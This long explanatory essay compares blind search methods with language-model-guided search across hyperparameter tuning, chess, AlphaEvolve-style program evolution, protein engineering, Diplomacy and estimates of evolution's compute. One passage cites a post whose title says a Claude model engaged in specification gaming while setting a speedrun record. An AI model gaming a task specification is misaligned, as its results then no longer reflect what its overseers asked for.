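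- **CMA-ES** (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a form of artificial evolution. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud, moves the centre of the cloud towards the ones that score best, and stretches the cloud in the directions where it finds them. If deeper networks do well only with lower learning rates, the cloud tilts until the method changes both together. Natural selection finds such coordinated changes much harder.

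Both are blind searches in the sense used here, since they have only the permitted settings and the scores to go on.

| Method | Bits per byte | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to edit the code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, free to edit the code | 0.9814 | 12% |
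| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, confined to the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, did worse than random search when it could change only the 14 settings. From one trial to the next, it changed the settings about a seventh as much as TPE did, and after 24 hours it had barely improved on Karpathy's settings. Random search lost more than half its trials to memory failures but still did better because it tried a much wider range of settings.

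Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models of early 2026, could rewrite any part of the training program and performed about as well as TPE. Their results differed by 0.0002, about a tenth of the typical variation between runs. The budget also favoured the language models because it did not count the time they spent working out their next proposal.

In the hybrid, CMA-ES runs the search, and on 30% of trials a language model receives the position and shape of the cloud and may replace the proposed settings. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes (amounts of text to process at once) of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and switched the network to a way of relating distant words that needs less computation. That trial was the best so far in its run. But the language model chose 32% of the trials in that run and found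 25% of the improvements, so its picks were no better on average than those of CMA-ES. When Ferreira and colleagues let Qwen choose 80% of the trials, the hybrid's score worsened to 0.9902.

The blind methods had plenty of human help. A script extracted the 14 settings from Karpathy's program, but the researchers set the range of each by hand, and every method started from Karpathy's values. A program that guessed each byte at random would need 8 bits per byte. People had already reduced that to 0.991, and the methods competed over a further reduction of 0.017.

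By May 2026, Ferreira and colleagues had added more runs and newer models. Over eight runs, TPE's average improved to 0.9755. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.9752 while choosing among the 14 settings, so a strong language model doesn't necessarily lose in a narrow search space, though Qwen had. The hybrid with Opus 4.6 still led with 0.9738, though its lead fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same hybrid with Opus 4.7 did worse, at 0.9764. Considerably stronger models released since then may do better.

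### A good default and a short budget

A language model's early lead can come from the starting point it is given rather than from its own choices. For *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku, a small model, choose a learning method and its settings for eight standard tables of data. The first trial reached an average accuracy of 88.7%, compared with 83.7% for random search. But the researchers had set that trial to a fixed default, as is common in such systems. The default was a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote. Over the next 11 trials, the model's own suggestions raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, but they brought no improvement on the data held back for the final test.

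Rodrigues and colleagues then gave random search the same default. It trailed the language model by 0.20 points after two trials, was about level after five, and led by 0.37 after twelve. Without the default, random search needed between five and twelve trials to reach 88.7%. The most useful human knowledge in this experiment therefore fit in one line of code, and it worked as well with blind search as with a language model.

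On one of the eight tables, which describes the outlines of vehicles, the classical methods found settings that were 6 to 9 points more accurate on the final test. The language model never found those settings, even with 40 trials. It stayed close to the default and kept proposing settings that would usually be reasonable.

With very few trials, strong language models do much better than blind search. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) allowed five trials on each of 30 machine-learning research programs. On its scale, 0 means no better than the starting settings and 1 means matching the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.31, while random search averaged −0.03 and TPE −0.11. Five trials give a blind method almost nothing to learn from, and the most common implementation of TPE picks its first ten trials at random.

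The scoring was somewhat unfair to the blind methods because it counted the last trial instead of the best one. A language model can repeat its best settings at the end, while random search's fifth guess is on average no better than its first. But several small language models could also repeat their best settings and averaged only about 0.02, so the scoring rule probably doesn't explain the whole lead. Here too, people had set the search space, because the permitted values came from each project's own scripts and documentation.

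Together these experiments suggest that TPE overtakes language models as the number of trials grows. Knowledge of neural networks helps a lot over five trials, but over 300 trials TPE can learn most of what it needs from the scores. Running 300 trials is practical when each takes five minutes, but many experiments take months.

### Chess

Language models are trained on far more opening manuals, annotated games and arguments about endgames than any player could read in a lifetime, but most general models still play badly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated them against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. Only one, OpenAI's o3, was better than the average chess.com user, whose rating is 611. World champion level is above 2800.

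*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) tested newer models against weakened versions of Stockfish. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about level with Stockfish at a setting of 2200, which is stronger than most club players, but it only had to choose each move from a list that Stockfish drew from its own top 20. Five other models got the same help against Stockfish at 1320 and usually ended up in hopeless positions, as did a player that chose at random. A version of Grok that reasons step by step before moving roughly matched Stockfish at 1320, while a version that doesn't reason lost badly.

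Those settings are far below what the engine can do. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) rates Stockfish's lowest skill level at about 1320 and its highest at 3200 or more. At the lowest level the program still searches, but it often plays one of the worse moves it finds. Stockfish 8 needed only the speed of a 1994 desktop computer to reach Kasparov's level, so beating a model that has read the whole chess literature doesn't require a large machine.

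A language model learns from reading about chess which moves tend to look sensible. But a single overlooked reply can decide a game, and an engine checks the replies. Only the rules of chess limit which moves an engine may consider. Engines aren't blind either, though. Stockfish's evaluation, for example, contains a lot of chess knowledge, stored as numbers that a search can use millions of times a second.

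Language models can play chess well once they get chess knowledge in a more suitable form. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a version of Meta's Llama trained for chess reached an estimated rating of 2630, which is grandmaster level. The same paper cites an estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old general model, so ratings depend heavily on the scale and on how researchers present the game. Search also helps. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that Schultz and colleagues combined a language model with search, and the system reached grandmaster level while searching about as little as a human player does.

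These tests include no models released after early 2026. A model that can program could also write a chess engine using alpha-beta search, a standard textbook algorithm, and let the engine choose the moves instead of choosing each one itself.

### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

Google DeepMind built two well-known systems on the idea that a language model should write programs that solve a problem, instead of solving it directly. FunSearch appeared in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. Both run a loop:

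1. People write a program that scores solutions, and usually a simple first attempt.
2. The system picks some high-scoring programs from its archive and shows them to a language model.
3. The language model writes a new version.
4. The system runs the new program and scores the result.
5. If the program works and scores well enough, it goes into the archive, and the loop starts again.

Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) explain in *ImprovEvolve* that FunSearch evolves a single function, while AlphaEvolve can change several marked blocks of a longer program. AlphaEvolve's archive uses MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind so that the search doesn't settle on one design too soon.

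One of AlphaEvolve's test problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best published sum was 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586. A computer can easily check that the circles don't overlap, so the problem is well suited to this loop.

A language model can propose the mutations in an evolutionary search. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues compared such mutations with random ones. They put between one and five bugs into a small program that checks whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even, then counted how often a single mutation fixed every bug. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as they added bugs, and random mutation never fixed the program with five bugs. The success rate of a language model trained on programmers' code changes fell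 much less.

The arithmetic resembles Yudkowsky's argument about adaptations with several parts. If a random change has one chance in 1,000 of fixing a particular bug, the chance of fixing five at once is one in 10¹⁵. Someone who understands the program can see that all five lines are wrong. But a full evolutionary search would do better than random mutation does in this test, because if fixing one bug raises the score, selection can keep that repair while the search continues. Short programs like this one are also common in the code that language models learn from.

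### Is evolution doing the work?

Systems in the style of AlphaEvolve have elaborate rules for choosing parents, keeping the archive varied and rejecting programs too similar to earlier ones. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested how much this machinery adds in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods:

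- **Random sampling** asks the language model for up to 2,000 separate programs and keeps the best.
- **Sequential sampling** asks for 20 programs at a time and shows the model three working programs from the previous batch, which it picks without regard to their scores.

Each method could spend $20 per problem on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and random sampling did so on four. On ten programming-contest problems, where each method wrote 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, so some of these results may be due to luck, but ShinkaEvolve clearly had no large advantage.

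Even "random sampling" takes its programs from a model that has read much of the world's mathematics and code, so this is not a success for blind search. Gideoni and colleagues removed nearly all of the selection but kept the knowledge, and the results were about as good. Sutton could also find some support here, since human expertise about how to search turned out to matter little.

A later paper, *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, September 2026), looked for the simplest method that does well. It kept only the best program so far and asked the model for 512 revisions of it at a time. With a small open model from OpenAI, this reached 2.635983 on the circle problem, slightly better than AlphaEvolve and every other published method. The run took 14 rounds, or about 7,000 programs, and finished in under five hours. On a second problem, the paper tried adding an archive,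 rewards for variety and several other mechanisms, but none of them helped significantly.

*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, November 2026) gave every method 600,000 tokens per problem, worth about four dollars, on 40 programming-contest problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the programs.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate programs, none of them revised | 96 | 1,426 |
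| ShinkaEvolve, as Xu and colleagues reimplemented it | 27 | 1,402 |
| Repeated revision in short, independent attempts | 54 | 1,560 |

ShinkaEvolve fills its requests with old programs from the archive, so each new program uses more tokens and the budget runs out sooner. Revision did better than separate sampling because the model could see where a program had failed. On two other sets of problems, the difference between revision and separate sampling was too small to be sure of, but revision still did better than ShinkaEvolve.

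Xu and colleagues also tested how much the explanations helped. The model fully repaired a partly failing program on the next try 52% of the time when it was given error messages and results for each test case, compared with 36% when it was given only a total score and the number of cases that worked. Final scores were slightly lower without the explanations, but the difference could be chance. Random mutation can't use an error message, so only a searcher with some knowledge can exploit this information.

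### Hints and restated problems

Much of what looks like successful search in these experiments comes from how people set up the problem. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes expert advice, such as varying the circles' sizes and perhaps putting larger ones in the middle. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs with this advice, but in one of three with a plain description of the task.

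Six runs are too few to be sure of the effect. If the advice made no difference, four successes in six runs would still be split this way one time in five. The same advice made the simple methods worse, lowering random sampling's score from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling's from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that someone wrote the advice after watching ShinkaEvolve's mistakes, which other methods may not make.

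Beck and colleagues also got mixed results. Removing the advice and the starting program didn't hurt the results on the circle problem, where their method was already testing thousands of programs. Removing the starting program made the results clearly worse on a problem Erdős posed about overlapping functions. On a third problem, about sums and differences of whole numbers, the starting program seems to have hurt. It looked only at numbers below 250, but the best known solutions are sparse sets that run into the millions. The method reached 96% of AlphaEvolve's score, and 99% with a different model, no starting program and a note that good solutions are sparse.

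Restating a problem can matter more than the choice of search method. One of AlphaEvolve's problems asks how soon a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a sum of waves, can both stop taking negative values. Mathematicians had built candidate functions from a few standard pieces, with three adjustable numbers, and had got down to 0.3523. AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tried reached 0.3521 but got no further. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed more pieces and rescaled them to reduce the trouble caused by rounding errors. Every method, including plain random sampling, now reached 0.3482 on the same budget. Restating the problem lowered the figure by about 20 times as much as the earlier search had.

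Results on the old version plateaued because the better solutions lay outside the space it covered. People had to notice this and widen the space. A language model could in principle do the same, but the systems that Gideoni and colleagues tested worked from a fixed problem statement.

Packing hexagons shows that blind methods can profit from a good formulation too. The task is to fit 11 hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Kravatskiy and colleagues compare these results for the side of the large hexagon:

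| Method | Side length |
|---|---|
| Best human packing | 3.9434 |
| AlphaEvolve | 3.9301 |
| General-purpose mathematical solvers | 3.9249 |
| ImprovEvolve | 3.9245 |

The solvers are commercial and academic programs with no built-in knowledge of hexagons, and they beat AlphaEvolve after people had written the task as equations and inequalities. In ImprovEvolve, the system that Kravatskiy and colleagues built, a language model writes one routine that improves a packing and another that randomly changes it. A simple fixed loop then alternates between them, with large random changes at first and smaller ones later, and keeps any packing that is better.

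As in the tuning experiment, a mixture of knowledge and blind search performed best. A human expert then improved the evolved program with small changes, such as replacing its standard optimisation routine, after which it also found record packings for 14, 17 and 23 hexagons.

### Supplying papers and code

In most of these comparisons, the language models relied on knowledge they had learned in training. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of knowledge that models could look up. They gave six AI agents (language models that can run programs and use other tools) six machine-learning tasks, including recognising birds and forecasting the weather. Each agent had up to 24 hours and ten attempts per task. It did every task once with a folder of relevant papers and code and once without.

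The folder helped in 20 of the 36 comparisons, hurt in 15 and made no difference in one. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The folder helped five of the six agents classify research papers by their citations, but four of the six did worse with it at forecasting electricity-transformer data.

This is weak evidence about the value of papers, because the agents hardly read them. They opened only 5.4% of the references in the folder, and they looked at any of the three best methods for the task in just 8 of the 36 cases. Five of the six agents could also search the internet in both conditions, but they almost never used it to look for existing methods. The agents mostly relied on what they had learned in training.

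Yang and colleagues let agents write any program, but the agents stayed close to what people had done before. About 45% of their designs matched a published human design in every main component, and another 28% differed in only one. Agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of 72 cases, most of them on a single task. Twenty-three designs didn't fit the pattern of human methods at all, and none of these ranked in the top quarter for its task. These results give some support to Sutton's worry that human data keep a system near what people already know, although ten attempts gave the agents little room to try risky ideas.

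More recent models can carry ideas from one field to another. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable set a record in a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible, cutting the time from 1.978 seconds to 1.828. It trained on small pictures first and enlarged them later, a trick common in speed contests on the larger ImageNet collection but absent from this contest's earlier record-setting programs. Claude Fable had no internet access, so it must have learned the trick in training or worked it out during the task. A blind optimiser that adjusts existing settings couldn't have found it, because no setting for it existed. Prime Intellect, an AI company, got a similar result when it gave newer models a research task without internet access. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the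 winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

### Which tasks favour which searcher

The results differ by type of task, and much of the difference comes from what people had settled beforehand.

| Type of task | What people supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a few settings, hundreds of trials | The settings, their ranges and a good starting point | Blind optimisers level with strong language models, hybrids sometimes ahead |
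| Choosing a few settings, five trials | The permitted values and a working baseline | Strong language models well ahead |
| Chess | The rules, and knowledge in the engine's evaluation | Engines far ahead of general language models |
| Repairing a program with several bugs in one step | The program and a test | Language model far ahead of random mutation |
| Packing and similar geometry | A precise mathematical statement | Solvers competitive, mixtures best |
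| Writing programs for open-ended problems | A score, and often hints or a first attempt | Only methods with a language model took part |

Blind search does well when the space is small and nearby candidates have similar scores. If each of the 14 settings had ten possible values, there would be 10¹⁴ combinations. TPE and CMA-ES needed only about 300 trials to find good ones because they could use earlier scores to choose what to try next. The space of programs is much larger. A keyboard can produce about 10¹⁹⁷⁸ different texts of 1,000 characters, and almost none of them run, so almost none earn a score. Until it happens on a working program, a blind search has no scores to guide it, which is probably why nobody entered one in the open-ended races.

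Comparing the two directly also understates what a knowledgeable system can do, because it can use blind search as a tool. A language model that writes code can run TPE on 14 settings whenever that is the best approach. The hybrids of 2026 also used TPE, but in a fixed way that people had designed. TPE can't use advice about batch sizes unless somebody builds a system that supplies it.

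## When trials are slow, costly or hard to score

AlphaGo Zero could finish a practice game in little more than a minute, and the rules determined who had won. When blind optimisers matched language models at tuning a small network, each trial took five minutes and produced an exact score. In many other searches, trials are slower or harder to score. A plant breeder waits a season for each trial, and a drug company may wait years for a result that is then disputed.

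### What a trial costs

The cost of a search is

total cost = number of trials × cost per trial

Suppose a blind search needs a million trials, and knowledge cuts that by a factor of 1,000.

| Each trial takes | Blind search (1,000,000 trials) | With knowledge (1,000 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| a second | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| a week | 19,000 years | 19 years |

The knowledge shortens the search by the same factor in both rows. With one-second trials, though, someone without it can still get the same answer by running the computer for 12 days. With one-week trials, only the search that uses the knowledge ends within a lifetime. Cheaper computation, which Sutton's argument relies on, doesn't help if the week is spent growing cells or waiting for concrete to set.

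A laboratory can run many trials side by side, so the wait may be much shorter than the table suggests, but the total cost stays the same. At $1,000 a trial, the blind search costs a billion dollars and the search guided by knowledge costs a million. Knowledge also costs money, and it may not be worth paying for when trials are cheap. If a trial costs a tenth of a cent, the blind search costs $1,000, which is less than the cost of an expert's time for a week.

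Simulation can turn a slow trial into a fast one, but building a simulator takes either a good understanding of the system or enough records of past trials to train a model.

Scores can also be noisy. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats, so measuring ten times as precisely takes 100 times as many trials. Natural selection is noisy too, which is why most helpful mutations disappear by chance.

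### Natural evolution

Evolution is the largest blind search we know of. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. The higher number is about 2¹³³, so if each creature had been a pass-or-fail test of a random genome, the search could have found only about 133 bits of design. The human genome holds some six billion bits. Baum also concluded that evolution can't have relied on brute force. It had graded scores, like the lock that shows how many bits are right, and it built on what already worked.

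How much computing would it take to repeat the search? Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known estimate while trying to predict when someone could train a transformative AI (TAI), one with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. One of her six approaches assumes that the training would need as much computation as all the animal brains in our evolutionary history:

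10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations

The first number is roughly the time since the earliest neurons appeared, about 600 million years ago. The second is based on the assumption that 10²¹ animals are alive at any moment, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performs 10,000 operations a second. Cotra says she spent less time on this approach than on any other.

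Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead. They estimated that the world contains 10²⁵ neurons at any time, and asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of their activity in one year. They arrived at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much detail the simulation needs, since a very simple model of a neuron takes 1,000 operations per second and a realistic electrical one takes 1.2 million. Over the whole year, the total is between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, with Cotra's figure near the bottom of the range.

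Google trained its PaLM language model with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 2022, according to Epoch AI, a research group that summarised Cotra's report. Reaching 10⁴¹ would take 4 × 10¹⁶ times as many. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach that level in 28 years, but spending would have to keep rising for decades. If spending stayed flat and the compute a dollar buys grew 1.5-fold a year, it would take 94 years.

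These estimates leave out the animals' environment, whose physics a simulation would have to compute. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022) accepts that a literal rerun of evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans, but doubts how Cotra arrived at the figure. A better estimate would need to establish how coarse a simulated world could be and still produce intelligent life. Shulman and Bostrom think a simple artificial environment, built to reward reasoning, would probably work better than a copy of nature. Cotra concedes that for animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

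We may also have been lucky. Any species that asks how hard intelligence is to evolve must live on a planet where intelligence did evolve, so we can't infer from our own existence how often evolution fails to produce it. If evolution succeeds on one in a million planets with life, rerunning it until it succeeded would take a million Earths on average, or 10⁴⁷ operations on Cotra's figures. Shulman and Bostrom find that the evolutionary record rules out many specific ways in which intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve, but not all of them.

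Other factors make the estimates too high. Natural selection didn't specifically favor intelligence. Much of it was driven by contests between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer running artificial evolution could avoid a lot of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom say that the saving might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell. That is equivalent to between 17 and 83 useful bits gained by knowing roughly what one is looking for.

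In practice nobody is likely to repeat evolution, and the explanation in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* fits the cost formula well. Automated search is good at designing things that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers, which a computer can test thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, rests on a few simple principles, and a single test can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. People invented all the well-known learning algorithms and left only some of the settings to automated search.

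Still, evolution produced things that no designer has matched. Bacteria build copies of themselves out of sugar and salts in under an hour. Cotra cites a brief comparison by Paul Christiano in which human technologies used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. People also learn from far less data than language models do. By Cotra's conversion, a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training data, and nearly 5,000 to read the 14.8 trillion tokens behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Part of our advantage is the inherited head start that Karpathy described, which also came from evolution's blind search.

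### Protein engineering

Biologists run artificial evolution in the laboratory, and they have also tried designing from theory and, more recently, training models. Their field is therefore one of the few where we can compare these approaches on trials that cost real money.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, so a chain of just 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. The introduction to *PRIZM*, a recent method for improving proteins, describes two main traditions: rational design, which uses what people know about a protein's structure and how it works, and directed evolution, which repeats rounds of mutation and selection. Directed evolution typically involves libraries of between 100,000 and 100 million variants (Schmitt, Schneider and colleagues, 2023, *Quantification of evolved DNA-editing enzymes at scale with DEQSeq*). Even 100 million is a tiny fraction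 of 10¹³⁰, so people usually start with a protein that already does the job a little.

#### Design from theory

For decades, researchers have tested designed enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions) on the Kemp elimination, a reaction that removes a hydrogen nucleus from a carbon atom. *Spiers Memorial Lecture*, a survey of engineered enzymes, describes how designers first use quantum mechanics to calculate the arrangement of atoms at the reaction's point of highest energy. They place a few amino acids around that arrangement where they should help the reaction, then search by computer for a known protein that can hold them in position. Finally, they test the most promising candidates.

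*Recent advances in rational approaches for enzyme engineering* reports that eight of the 59 designs made for the Kemp elimination in one project worked. That is a remarkable success rate given how many sequences there are, but the enzymes were weak. On the usual measure of efficiency, one called KE07 scored 12, and random mutation and selection raised that to 2,600. Another, KE59, went from 163 to as much as 600,000 after 16 rounds of directed evolution and some stabilizing changes. *Emergence of specific binding and catalysis from a designed generalist binding protein* gives a range of 0 to 200 for computed Kemp enzymes before anyone improved them.

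Selection needs a starting variant that works at least slightly, and theory supplied one. Trial and error then produced most of the improvement, including changes that the designers had missed. Researchers could explain some of these changes afterwards, for example by showing that the improved enzymes held their target more tightly.

The changes that stabilised KE59, by contrast, were consensus mutations, which replace an unusual amino acid with the one most common at that position in related natural proteins. You can make one without knowing why that amino acid is the most common.

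Knowledge can also improve the random part of the search. In *Enriching productive mutational paths accelerates enzyme evolution*, researchers removed mutations likely to destabilise the protein before building their library. Five rounds then produced a Kemp enzyme that speeds up the key step more than 100-million-fold. It is about as active as an enzyme others had evolved earlier, but the two differ in 29 places, so the search didn't depend on finding a single best answer.

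*Using structured libraries, selection, and machine learning* measured such a saving directly, though with a catalyst made of DNA. A library that kept to the molecule's known folding pattern contained about 40 times as many different working sequences as one made by random mutation, which amounts to a little over five useful bits.

#### Learning from the tests themselves

A model can learn from a project's own results and suggest which variants to test next. In *Cell-Free Protein Synthesis*, a set of neural networks did this for a protease, an enzyme that cuts other proteins. The networks received only labels for the amino acids, with no information about their chemistry. They proposed variants that were predicted to score well or whose predicted scores were uncertain, and the researchers tested 10 in one region of the protein and 32 in another. Both the average and the best scores improved.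 By the definition used here, this is still blind search, like TPE, because everything the networks learned about proteins came from the scores.

Such models help most when mutations interact. If two changes are valuable only together, testing them one at a time misses the pair, but a model trained on variants with several changes can predict it. *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning-Assisted Enzyme Engineering* reports a test on the protein GB1, for which an earlier project had measured variants with all possible combinations at four positions, 160,000 in principle. In a simulation using those measurements, the model-guided search beat the one-step-at-a-time method.

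When the effects of separate changes add up, a much cruder method is enough. *Effective engineering of a ketoreductase* describes an enzyme for making part of a cancer drug. In six rounds, its developers found a version with ten changes that worked 64 times as fast. At five positions they had 6, 14, 10, 5 and 7 promising amino acids. That makes 29,400 combinations, which would have filled nearly a thousand test plates with repeats and controls. If the effects add, about 42 measurements are enough, one for each amino acid at each position. The developers acknowledge that, at first glance, their model may have done little more than add these effects. Most of the saving in measurements would then have come from one correct assumption about the problem, that the effects add.

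#### Patterns from nature

A protein language model learns to predict amino acids in natural proteins much as a text model learns to predict words. Evolution discarded most sequences that didn't work, so the surviving ones contain a lot of information about what works. *Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation* reports that these models can predict how a mutation will affect a protein without any tests of that protein. In *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment*, Ibarraran, Chennakesavalu and colleagues (2026) started with such a model and adjusted it using how variants ranked in laboratory tests. The adjusted model generated good, varied sequences from fewer measurements than competing methods needed.

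Newer systems design proteins from scratch. *BoltzGen*, from 2025, generated 60,000 nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies) for each of nine target proteins. Its developers picked 15 per target to test, 135 in all, compared with the 100,000 or more in a directed-evolution library. They got strong binders for six of the nine targets. None of the nine resembled any protein whose structure biologists had recorded in a bound state, so the system can't simply have copied an answer.

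That isn't a measured speed-up, because nobody ran directed evolution on the same nine targets. Results also vary a lot between projects. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* reports antibodies that matched the computer's design almost atom for atom, but so few designs worked that the researchers had to screen large numbers in yeast. *Evidence-aware comparison of sequence-centric machine learning for antibody discovery and optimization* treats results like these as coming from separate campaigns rather than a standard benchmark, so we can't infer much about one campaign from the hit rate in another.

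In *Efficient design of meganucleases using a machine learning approach*, Zaslavskiy, Bertonati and colleagues (2014) trained a model to design enzymes that cut DNA at a chosen place. It produced enzymes as good as those from the standard laboratory method with less than a hundredth as many screening experiments, and it succeeded up to four times as often as the best physics-based models. This fits Sutton's argument, since a general method that learned from data did better than models built on people's theory of how proteins hold together. But its advantage over the standard method, which screens blindly, was far larger.

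A saving like this is worth more when each test is expensive. *Recent advances on protein engineering for improved stability* describes machine learning as especially useful when screening is expensive or slow. *Bayesian optimization with evolutionary and structure-based regularization for directed protein evolution* states the assumption behind the whole approach, that querying the model is much cheaper than running the experiment. This is nearly always true, but it matters less when a laboratory can test millions of variants in one tube and keep those that survive.

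An AI with all recorded knowledge would have both the chemistry that people worked out and the sequences they collected. The sequences seem more useful at present. They are human knowledge only in the sense that people read and recorded them, since evolution produced them through trial and error. They probably help less with reactions that no organism needs. For one such reaction, the Kemp elimination, designers had to start with chemistry.

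### Playing with people

Some trials are hard to score because the result depends on what people do. In the board game Diplomacy, for example, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write down their orders in secret and reveal them together. An army rarely gets far without support from another player's army, so even rivals have to cooperate. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

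*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, a program that learned entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the full seven-player game, an average player scores one-seventh, about 14%. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, scored 11%, while one SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1%.

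Both programs were good at the game when the other players shared their conventions. If I order my army to support your attack on Munich and you attack Berlin, we both fail, although either plan would have worked if we had agreed on it. Self-play settles on some set of conventions, but nothing makes it settle on human ones, or even on the same ones each time. When researchers trained DORA a second time from a different random start, one copy of either version scored only 3–8% against six copies of the other.

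In a two-player contest, self-play can in principle find a strategy that doesn't lose on average to anyone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that once cooperation matters, this guarantee disappears "even with *infinite* compute and memory". Their program, Diplodocus, also practised against itself, but it paid a penalty for straying from human habits. It maximised

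expected score − λ × (distance from human play)

where the distance measures how far its move probabilities are from those of a network that imitates people, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and B is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 0.1, the best compromise is to play B 23% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it is to play B almost always. During practice the program imagined a mixture of players with different values of λ, some of whom stuck closely to human habits. When it chose its own moves, it used a low value and played to win.

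Bakhtin and colleagues tested it against other programs and in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans, who didn't know which player was the program.

| Program | Use of human games | Score among programs | Score among humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for straying, larger | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty for straying, smaller | 29% | 26% |
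| BRBot | Trained to beat imitations of people | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Began with human play, then ordinary self-play | 15% | – |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| SL (an older program) | Imitation only | 6% | – |

The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is large enough to trust. But each program played only 50 games, so the margins of error are wide, and Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best humans.

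Starting from human games wasn't enough, as DNVI's score shows, because its play drifted away from ours as it practised. In Go, compute made up for the missing human games within a day, but in Diplomacy more self-play would only have made DORA better at playing with itself. It could have learned our conventions by playing with people, but only at human speed. Playing as many practice games as AlphaGo Zero did, 4.9 million, would take nearly 1,700 years at three hours a game, one after another, and each game would need six human opponents.

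Most of the missing knowledge was fairly shallow and concerned what people usually do. If conversation were added, a program would also need a language such as English, which nothing in self-play would lead it to invent. General language models already know English. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), models with no special training played the full game with negotiation, and larger models generally did better. However, they made many errors, and their opponents were copies of a small language model, so we can't compare their scores with Diplodocus's.

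### Choosing AI experiments

An experiment in AI research usually takes longer than a game of Go but less time than a drug trial. It runs on a computer but may take hours or weeks, so it matters which experiments a researcher chooses. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well language models make that choice.

They wrote eight new research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and kept the details secret so that no model could have seen them. The model under test acts as the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then decides what to try next. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 processor and can last at most 120 hours in total, with no limit on how much the Researcher can think in that time.

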